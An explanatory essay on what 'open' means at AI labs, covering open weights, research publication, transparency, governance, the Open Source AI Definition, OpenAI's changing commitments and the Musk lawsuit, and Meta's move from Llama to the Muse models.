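# What "open" means at AI labs, and the risks of each kind of openness

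## What can "open" mean when an AI lab uses the word?

Openness in artificial intelligence is how much people outside a developer can obtain, examine, change or influence what it makes and does. AI labs, the companies and institutes that build large models, have used the word "open" for at least five practices: giving away a trained model, publishing research, disclosing facts about their systems to the public, disclosing such facts to regulators, and letting outsiders share in decisions. A lab can do any one of these without doing the others. OpenAI has the word in its name, but its ChatGPT is a standard example of a closed system.

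The word "open" has no settled meaning in AI. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that "open" and "open source" were often used as aspiration or marketing and gave little technical information. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) still reported no single agreed definition. The label can also have legal value. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a model with an open-source licence may be exempt from some reporting and oversight duties under the European Union's AI Act. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company uses the label without being open in practice.

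### What a model is, and what it means to hold one

A language model is a program that predicts what text should come next after a given text. Its behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, runs the program over an enormous body of text (the training data), and uses training code to keep adjusting the weights so that the predictions improve. Other code collects and filters the data beforehand. The final weights hold what the model has learned, but nobody can read it from them the way a programmer reads a program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines a model as the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the weights, and the code that runs them.

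With a closed model, the user sends text to the developer's servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and gets text back, but cannot see what happens in between. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the hidden steps may include pre-processing, several models and post-processing, so a researcher trying to measure a model may be measuring a filter instead. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban an account, or retire the model.

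Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine they control, so the developer does not see what they ask. They can see the probability the model gives to every possible next piece of text, while a user of a closed app usually sees only the piece the model picked. They can also keep the weights and run the model again years later, though *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cautions that an exact rerun also depends on software, hardware and settings.

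They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to change its weights and behaviour. A hospital could do this without its patient notes ever leaving the building. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals, even by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets has weakened safeguards. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor the model and intervene.

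Having the file for one of the largest models isn't enough to use it, because running it takes a lot of computing power and some expertise. Many people therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. Day to day, this is much like using a closed model, except that they can switch hosts or move the model to their own machines.

### Five forms, and five questions to ask of each

"Open weights" means that the lab lets anyone download, run and modify a model's weights, whether or not it also releases the data and code used to make them. The French company Mistral released the weights of its model Mixtral this way, but not the training data.

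Research publication means releasing methods and findings in enough detail for others to use or check them. DeepMind published a paper on its language model Gopher but did not release the model, roughly the reverse of what Mistral did.

Public transparency means publishing facts about a lab's models, tests, incidents and rules. The usual example is a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It describes the model without giving readers anything they can run.

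Transparency to regulators means disclosing information to a public authority, often in confidence. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but those reports don't have to be made public.

Open governance gives outsiders a say in a lab's decisions, or power to check them. BigScience is an extreme case because outsiders more or less made up the lab. More than 1,000 researchers, in over 30 working groups, built the language model BLOOM together. At a company, the equivalent would be something like a board seat that management cannot take away. Discussions of open AI often skip this form. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) sorted 98 concepts of openness from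 across the academic literature, from open access to open surgery, and found three broad themes: interaction between inside and outside, freedom, and inclusiveness. Debate about AI has focused mostly on access to components and much less on who gets to take part.

To understand any lab's claim to be open, it helps to ask what the lab releases, to whom, whether it can withdraw the release later, who decides, and what the recipient can do with it.

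| Form | What the lab releases | To whom | Can it withdraw it? | Who decides | What the recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | The trained numbers, usually with code to run them | Anyone | No | The lab, once | Run, study, fine-tune and pass on the model |
| Research publication | Methods and findings | Anyone | No, but it can stop publishing | The lab | Check the work or build on it, given data and computing power |
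| Public transparency | Facts about models, tests, incidents and rules | Everyone | Not past facts; future ones, unless law requires them | The lab or lawmakers | Compare, criticise, apply pressure |
| Transparency to regulators | Facts or access, often confidential | A public authority | Yes if voluntary, no if law requires it | The lab or lawmakers | Question, investigate, sometimes order changes |
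| Open governance | A say, or a power to check | Particular outsiders | Yes, if the lab can rewrite the rules | Whoever controls the rules | Advise, vote or block |

The forms of openness differ most in whether a lab can withdraw them. As Tse and colleagues note, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A licence can forbid certain uses of a downloaded model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that such terms are often hard to enforce. By contrast, a lab that promises disclosure or gives outsiders a vote can end the arrangement later unless a law or contract requires it to continue.

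### Solaiman's gradient

Access to a model also comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, drawing on systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example, and outsiders may see only samples that the developer chose.
2. Gradual or staged: access widens over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime.
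3. Hosted: people use the model through a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
4. API: other programs can query the model, as with OpenAI's GPT-3. This allows more research, and the developer can still track users and cap their use.
5. Downloadable: the weights go out but other components, such as the training data, may not. Meta's OPT-175B was one of these.
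6. Fully open: everything goes out, data included, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

As access becomes more open, audits and outside research get easier and risks get harder to control. Solaiman treats gating, or admitting only approved users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads, since an approved user can pass the files on.

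The gradient is a clear improvement on "open versus closed", but its levels don't all fit neatly on a single scale. Staged release is a schedule, while the other levels are amounts of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and has long been downloadable. The levels also measure access to a system more than the openness of the lab. A developer could keep a model fully closed and show a regulator everything, or release every file and give nobody outside any influence over what it builds next. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) also distinguishes making a component available from giving people access to it, which depends on their resources, how usable the component is, and whether it serves their purpose.

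### Why "open source" fits AI badly

In software, open source means that everyone receives the source code and may use, study, modify and share the program for any purpose. This works because programmers themselves change a program by editing its source code. Anyone who has the source code of the Linux operating-system kernel, for example, can read, edit and rebuild it just as its developers do.

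A model has no obvious equivalent of source code. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, which doesn't require the original training data, so the weights look like the source. But the weights alone aren't enough to find out why the model gives a certain answer, or to remove something from the training data and retrain. For those purposes, the source looks more like the data plus the training code. Even the developer may struggle to reproduce the same model in a second training run.

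The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition kept the four freedoms and required developers to share the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers do not have to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides it into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on. They must say where to find public data and where to get data that third parties supply or sell. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

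Because people must be free to use a system "for any purpose", a licence that bans harmful uses disqualifies a model, even if the ban is well meant. Meta's licence for its Llama models fails for this reason, and so would the Responsible AI Licenses that some developers wrote to prevent misuse. The Initiative regards safety rules as a matter for regulation and other separate discussions.

Critics mostly objected to the treatment of data. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's own forum, Sam complained that the drafting process had left out training data. The case for requiring the data is good, and the Initiative has published some of the evidence for it. In its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes a study of Olmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its full training data and copies saved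 during training. Researchers inserted new information into the data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

The objection to a full-data rule is that it would exclude nearly every capable model. Laws that permit training on a text often don't permit redistributing it. Privacy law protects health records, and what counts as public domain varies by country. The Initiative argues that the rule would shrink open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed competitors kept training on everything else.

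This seems right about the strict rule, but the milder rule also excludes nearly every capable model. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Limits on redistribution can't be the whole explanation, because the definition accepts a description of any data that can't be shared. More likely, the labs prefer not to describe their data. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property, privacy and fear of misuse among developers' reasons for holding components back. Fuller release is possible. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

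The definition is not much use as a description of the market, and Joomla Community Magazine reported the complaint that no major commercial release met it. But this counts less against it as a standard to aim at, which can survive being unpopular with the companies that fall short. Many users don't seem to mind whether a model meets the definition. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that they judged openness by what they could do with the weights. The Open Source Initiative has itself reopened the question two years after version 1.0, through a series of small discussion meetings called *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

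### What openness gives, and whether it spreads power

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*), Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) asked what a recipient gains from even the most generous release. They looked at the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into AI, and concluded that openness offers three things: transparency, since outsiders can inspect the system; reusability, since others can run it for their own ends; and extensibility, since others can build on it.

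None of these provides the computing power needed to train a rival model or serve one to millions of people. A start-up that builds on a large company's free model may still depend on that company for the next version. The company gets improvements from unpaid contributors, and its tools become the standard. On this argument, openness alone leaves power in AI as concentrated as before, and talk of openness can concentrate it further by helping large firms fend off regulation.

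Tse and colleagues disagree, and count lower barriers to entry and a wider spread of influence among the benefits of open weights. The disagreement is partly about which part of the industry is being considered. Free weights help people who want to build or adapt applications, but they do much less for anyone who wants to train a leading model from scratch. Widder, Whittaker and West chiefly care about who has the power to train such models. Their claim is also about openness *alone*, so open weights could still matter more when combined with other measures, such as publicly funded computing.

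### Oversight, misuse prevention and accountability

Every form of openness can be tested for how it affects oversight, misuse prevention and accountability. Oversight means outsiders can find out what a lab and its models do, and can intervene. Misuse prevention means stopping people from using a model to do serious harm. Accountability means a lab has to answer for its conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

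A single release can do well on one test and badly on another. Open weights let a researcher probe a model without the developer's permission, which helps oversight of the model but reveals little about how the lab makes decisions. They also leave the developer unable to see or stop abuse. A confidential incident report doesn't help that researcher, but it may reach an official with the power to act on it. A system card can inform everyone and still produce no accountability if no reader can make the lab answer for what it contains. When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model and another person does harm with the result, it is unclear whether responsibility should lie with the lab, the person who altered the model, the company that hosted it, or only the person who used it.

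## How did OpenAI's meaning of "open" change?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research group whose founders expected to publish their work. By 2026 it was a large company selling access to closed models. Its leaders say "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and never obliged them to give away the science. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, says it promised to share its technology and broke the promise. Many of the founders' emails and OpenAI's tax filings are now public, so readers can check both accounts against what people wrote at the time.

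### 2015: publishing by default

*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the founding announcement, described a non-profit with no need to make money, co-chaired by Musk and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions.

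OpenAI's announcement makes a fairly soft promise to publish research, since encouraging people to publish doesn't commit anyone to publishing a particular result. Sharing patents means letting others use inventions that the owner could legally stop them from using. OpenAI promised nothing about trained weights, disclosure to regulators or giving outsiders a say. The word "open" appears in the announcement only as part of OpenAI's name.

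The founders made broader promises elsewhere. In an interview at the launch, Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When the interviewer asked whether its technology could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of just by Google. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI's application for tax exemption, in which OpenAI told the IRS, the US tax authority, that it intended "to make its research freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis" and had no plans to help develop commercial products.

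The founders also favoured openness because they worried about a single company controlling very powerful AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the founders' correspondence.) At the launch, Musk argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give AI to as many people as possible. On this view, openness was a safety measure because it would stop any small group from overpowering everyone else.

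### January 2016: openness as a tactic

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, disagreed with that view about three weeks after the launch, in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, on 2 January 2016. He was writing about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable so quickly that nobody has time to correct it. He reasoned that if this can happen, and if making an AI safe takes extra work, then giving away all of OpenAI's methods would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware skip that work and easily build a dangerous AI.

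Sutskever concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The exchange stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in a post answering Musk's lawsuit. The post's main text quotes only the first part of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat printed the rest, where he adds that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Researchers tend to want to publish, so a lab that lets them can hire better people. The remark is awkward for OpenAI because anyone who joined for that reason would have liked to know that the research director expected the sharing to end.

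But OpenAI did give the public a version of the same view. In a Reddit Q&A with its team that month, which Futurism reproduced, someone asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman replied that OpenAI would choose safety if the two could not be reconciled. He said that only the mission of benefiting humanity was immutable, and "Everything else is a tactic that helps us achieve that goal." For now, he said, the best tactic was to be "quite open", which meant publishing, open-sourcing code and working with universities and companies. He could already imagine writing proprietary code for an important partner, but only as a very rare exception.

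In the same session, Sutskever said that the "Open" in OpenAI meant wanting everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. He added that if OpenAI discovered something that made malicious systems easy to build, it would think very carefully about how to distribute the result. Andrej Karpathy, another founding researcher, had by then told an interviewer that OpenAI did not have to share everything, so its name was in that sense a misnomer, but that the spirit was to share by default.

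OpenAI publicly defined "open" as shared benefits eight years before it released the email. On Reddit, Brockman and Sutskever described a conflict that might arise and how they would handle it, but in the private email, Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open as a normal part of getting closer to its goal.

Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would keep changing its tactics, and promised that it would be open with the public about any change of approach unless explaining the change was itself unsafe. Outsiders got no say in those changes. When someone asked about an ethics committee, Sutskever answered that OpenAI was starting with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman and would expand it over time.

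### What OpenAI told the tax authority

US non-profits must describe their mission on their yearly tax returns, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording on OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. On the 2016 return, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

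Sharing plans and capabilities is closer to public transparency than to research publication, because a lab could tell everyone what it intends to build and how capable its systems are without explaining how to make them. OpenAI made this commitment on a tax return after Sutskever wrote his email, and it is broader than any commitment in the founding announcement.

The sentence is missing from the return for 2018 and every later one. Non-profits file a return after the year it covers has ended. The return for 2024, for example, came out in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore probably dropped the sentence in 2019. That year, it set up a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise more capital, as Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission*.

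On its tax return for 2021, OpenAI changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. On the return for 2024, it cut its mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That cut removed the claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had kept for six years longer than the line about sharing.

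### The 2018 Charter

The Charter is OpenAI's fullest statement of principle from its non-profit years. An earlier, undated "About" page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, helps to interpret it. On that page OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but added that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

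In its Charter, OpenAI set out how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One short paragraph, under the heading "Cooperative orientation", covers openness. It contains a commitment, a description of OpenAI's practice at the time and two predictions, which are easy to confuse.

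The Charter commits OpenAI to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Papers on a public website and downloadable weights fit this definition, but a ChatGPT subscription doesn't, because OpenAI can close the account. The Charter doesn't define the term, however, and OpenAI may have meant something looser.

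OpenAI said that "today" these goods included publishing most of its AI research, but it did not promise to continue. It predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Although OpenAI did not explicitly say that it would share more of this research, the natural reading in 2018 was that it would publish less about making models powerful and more about making them safe. That is a sensible policy for a lab that fears misuse, because any developer, including a rival, can use a published safety method, while publishing how to build a stronger model also helps reckless developers.

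The only reasons OpenAI gave for publishing less were safety and security. It did not mention competitors or revenue, although elsewhere in the Charter it wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would act to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

The Charter doesn't mention releasing weights and no longer mentions patents. On governance, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. This is a legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first, but OpenAI named nobody outside OpenAI who could enforce it. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This help might involve sharing a lot, but with one other lab and on terms agreed case by case.

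### From shared science to a free product

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for several months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out how it had built the model. Sutskever told an interviewer that year that competition was a bigger reason for this than safety, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

In the 2024 post, OpenAI defended its record mainly by pointing to how many people used its products. It wrote that hundreds of millions of people used a free version every day. Its examples included Albania using its products to speed up accession to the European Union and Iceland using them to preserve its language. It mentioned open-source contributions only briefly.

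Free access at this scale benefits users and fits the 2016 definition of "open" well, but it isn't any of the five forms of openness. A ChatGPT user can't inspect the model, alter it or keep a copy, and has no say in what OpenAI does next. Search engines are also free to hundreds of millions of people, and hardly anyone calls them open for that reason.

### gpt-oss and the return to open weights

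In spring 2025 OpenAI announced that it would release an open language model. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, explained that startups and developers had told the company they wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Closed models meet these needs badly or not at all.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had released other kinds of model in between, including Whisper and CLIP. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI reported that it came close to the company's closed model o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can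 run on some personal computers. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

OpenAI delayed the release more than once for further safety testing. Before releasing the models, it fine-tuned the larger one for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* points out that OpenAI didn't release the training data or training code.

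OpenAI's reasons for openness had also changed since 2015. It still wrote about lowering barriers for poorer countries and small organisations, but it also argued that open models complemented its paid ones, and that capable open models made in the United States would help expand "democratic AI rails". *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described a company that wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. That seems fair, since developers could now own a copy of a good OpenAI model while the best ones stayed closed.

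OpenAI followed with a smaller release on 29 October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes versions of the two models that are fine-tuned to sort messages according to a safety policy the user writes, and that have the same licence as the originals. OpenAI's main models have remained closed. Its release page lists GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several other products from July to early November 2026, none described as open-weight.

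### Altman's principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that power over very capable AI could end up with a handful of companies or with people in general, that the second was much better, and that OpenAI aimed to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI had the same worry about concentrated power in 2015, but its remedy is now access to its services, along with enormous investment in data centres to make them cheap.

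Altman did not promise to publish research or release weights. Outside the company's name, he used the word "open" only once, when he said that models should help secure open-source software. He called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but drew no conclusion about releasing weights now. He wrote that OpenAI's lesson from the episode was iterative deployment, which means putting successively stronger systems into use so that society can adapt to each.

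Two other commitments involve forms of openness. Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not just "by AI labs". This sounds like open governance and goes further than anything in the Charter, but it concerns decisions about AI in general. Altman did not say which of OpenAI's own decisions outsiders would share in, or how. A lab could sincerely support the principle by lobbying for legislation while giving outsiders no say in its release decisions.

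He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This is public transparency about policy, much as Brockman had offered on Reddit. It doesn't cover facts about models, tests or incidents. Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what it would tell them.

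The Charter was still on OpenAI's site in November 2026, linked from the page footer. Altman's essay doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound to provide public goods and share safety research, or which text it would follow if the two conflicted.

| Text | Research publication | Open weights | Public transparency | Transparency to regulators | Open governance |
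| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding announcement, 2015 | Encouraged, including code; patents shared | None | None | None | None |
| Reddit answers, 2016 | Yes, as the best tactic for now | None | Changes of approach | None | None |
| Tax return for 2016 | None specified | None | Plans and capabilities | None | None |
| Charter, 2018 | Most research for now, less expected later | None | None | None | Cooperation, no power to check |
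| *Our principles*, 2026 | None | None | Changes of principle | None | Democratic decisions about AI, no mechanism |

No entry in the table promises open weights. Altman came closest in his launch interview, but he was talking about whatever the group developed, not weights specifically. Critics who accuse OpenAI of breaking its word by keeping weights closed therefore have to rely on what its founders said in conversation. They have a better case in the written record on publishing and on sharing plans.

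### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. By 2023 he was running a competing AI company and complaining in public about OpenAI's name. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he chose the name because "OpenAI was created as an open source". He sued in March 2024 and again in federal court a few months later. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that the complaint centred on $38 million he had donated and on understandings he said he had reached with OpenAI's leaders at its founding. Sumability's *OpenAI Emails Reveal Musk Once Backed Away From Open Source* reports that he also accused OpenAI of failing to make its advances open source and freely available.

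The "Yup" email weakens this argument, since Musk agreed in it that OpenAI need not share the science, but doesn't entirely defeat it. Sutskever had written about danger as AI got closer, and someone can accept secrecy for that reason without accepting it for the sake of a product. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers answered more broadly that Musk's donations had no conditions, and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

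By then the case was mostly about money. Gulf News (2026) lists the main claims as breach of charitable trust (misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. Openness could matter to these claims as part of the purpose Musk gave the money for, but a jury could have decided them without settling what "open" meant.

The case decided neither question. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports the jury's finding that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder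 (2026), and called timing the only question in dispute. The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to be open. The emails released during the case are more useful on that question.

### A policy foreseen, or a retreat excused later?

Sutskever defined "open" as shared benefits, in private and in public, more than a year before OpenAI's leaders saw how much money they would need. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI invented that meaning to excuse its secrecy, because the obvious motive for secrecy was money. According to OpenAI's own timeline, its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI chose what went into that timeline as a party to a lawsuit, but emails from the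 period support it. In June 2017 Musk was looking for the cheapest way to ensure that computing power would not hold them back, and in July Sutskever guessed that the hardware might cost less than $10 billion. Discussions about a for-profit company came late that year.

So the strong form of the accusation is wrong. OpenAI's leaders expected to share less, and they said so in the Charter before they held back GPT-2.

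OpenAI's stated reasons for secrecy also changed. Until 2018 it told outsiders to expect secrecy for the sake of safety, described proprietary work as a very rare exception, and ruled out secrecy for private benefit. But when it withheld the details of GPT-4, its chief scientist gave competition as the more salient reason. The safety explanation is also harder to rely on because Altman now regards the decision to withhold GPT-2, OpenAI's best-known early case of withholding a model for safety, as a mistake. That doesn't show that later fears were mistaken too, since later models can do far more, but it means the growth of secrecy can't be explained simply as caution that proved right.

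OpenAI could reply that commercial secrecy isn't for private benefit. Leading models cost billions, the money comes from investors and customers, and giving the methods to competitors would put that money at risk. If the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the front, secrecy serves the mission, and Brockman had said that everything except the mission was a tactic. This position is coherent, and OpenAI's leaders may well believe it, but it would justify almost anything. Publishing in 2016, withholding in 2023 and releasing weights in 2025 all fit it equally well, so it can't be evidence that OpenAI foresaw any of them. Sutskever's email is better evidence because it predicted, mostly correctly, that OpenAI would become less open. The release of gpt-oss is only a partial exception, since OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

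The most plausible account is that OpenAI's leaders always meant to reserve the right to share less of their work, expected to use it for safety, and then used it largely for business reasons. They were more candid about reserving this right than about their change of reasons. Brockman had promised in 2016 to be transparent about changes in approach, and the Charter partly kept that promise. But it gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, although OpenAI's leaders had begun planning a for-profit company months earlier.

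## What have other labs meant by openness?

OpenAI never promised in writing to release weights. Meta came much closer in 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, committed the company to open-source AI in a public letter. Meta's later changes in policy are therefore easier to measure. Other labs range from Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases nearly everything.

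### Meta's "open source" and its conditions

Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta let businesses use Llama 2. A year later, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open source would win in AI as Linux had in operating systems. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

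Zuckerberg's most detailed reasons were commercial. Meta reaches much of its audience through phones whose rules Apple sets, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* reported that he gave this experience as a major reason for wanting open AI. He also argued that if outside developers built on Llama, chips and tools would be adapted to it, and Meta would get better systems for less money. Giving the model away would cost Meta little because selling access to models wasn't its business.

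He also argued that openness helps safety, because many people could inspect an open model and large institutions with more computing power could hold off small groups of bad actors. He thought a rival state such as China would probably steal closed American models anyway, so closing them would mainly keep them from start-ups, universities and small businesses.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allowed developers to use, copy, distribute and modify the model, with restrictions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. That affected only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's rivals. Developers had to display "Built with Llama" and avoid a list of banned uses. Meta gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that could interpret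 images.

The Open Source Initiative had rejected Meta's "open source" label since the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, and Llama was clearly less open than Meta claimed. But most developers outside Europe could download Llama, alter it and build a business on it, which was far more than OpenAI offered at the time.

### From caution to a closed model

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published another letter, about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than humans that helps each person pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he warned of "novel safety concerns" (quoted in Fortune) and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

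In 2024 Zuckerberg had presented openness as the safer course, but now he gave safety as a reason to limit it. The two positions are consistent if superintelligence carries dangers that Llama didn't, but he didn't say which ability would make a model too dangerous to release. Meta's commercial position had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Meta was spending heavily on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang.

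The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Muse Spark led on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with software tools). Those abilities matter most for cyberattacks, so danger doesn't easily explain why Meta started closing weights with this model.

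### Glimmer and the essay of August 2026

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. It has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, without Llama's limits on who may use the model and for what. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on the earlier "janky" licences.

Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger model, Muse Spark, according to its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Raschka pointed out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that outsiders could use Muse Spark only through Meta's API at the time. Verdict described three phases of training. Glimmer first learned to match the probabilities Muse Spark gives to each possible next piece of text. Meta then trained it on longer texts and examples of agentic work. In the last phase, Glimmer wrote its own answers and learned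 from Muse Spark's assessment of them, while also training on worked examples and rewards for success.

The first phase matters for openness because a student model learns much more from a full set of probabilities than from finished text, and users of a closed app don't usually see those probabilities. Meta could therefore pass on more of Muse Spark's ability than a rival could easily extract, while deciding how large and capable the free version would be.

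Zuckerberg defended the return to open releases in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. His safety argument was now about the balance of power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He concluded that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

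He was less sure about biology, where he saw few precedents for judging the risk. He wrote that governments should focus on controlling dangerous materials, because knowledge is harder to contain, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

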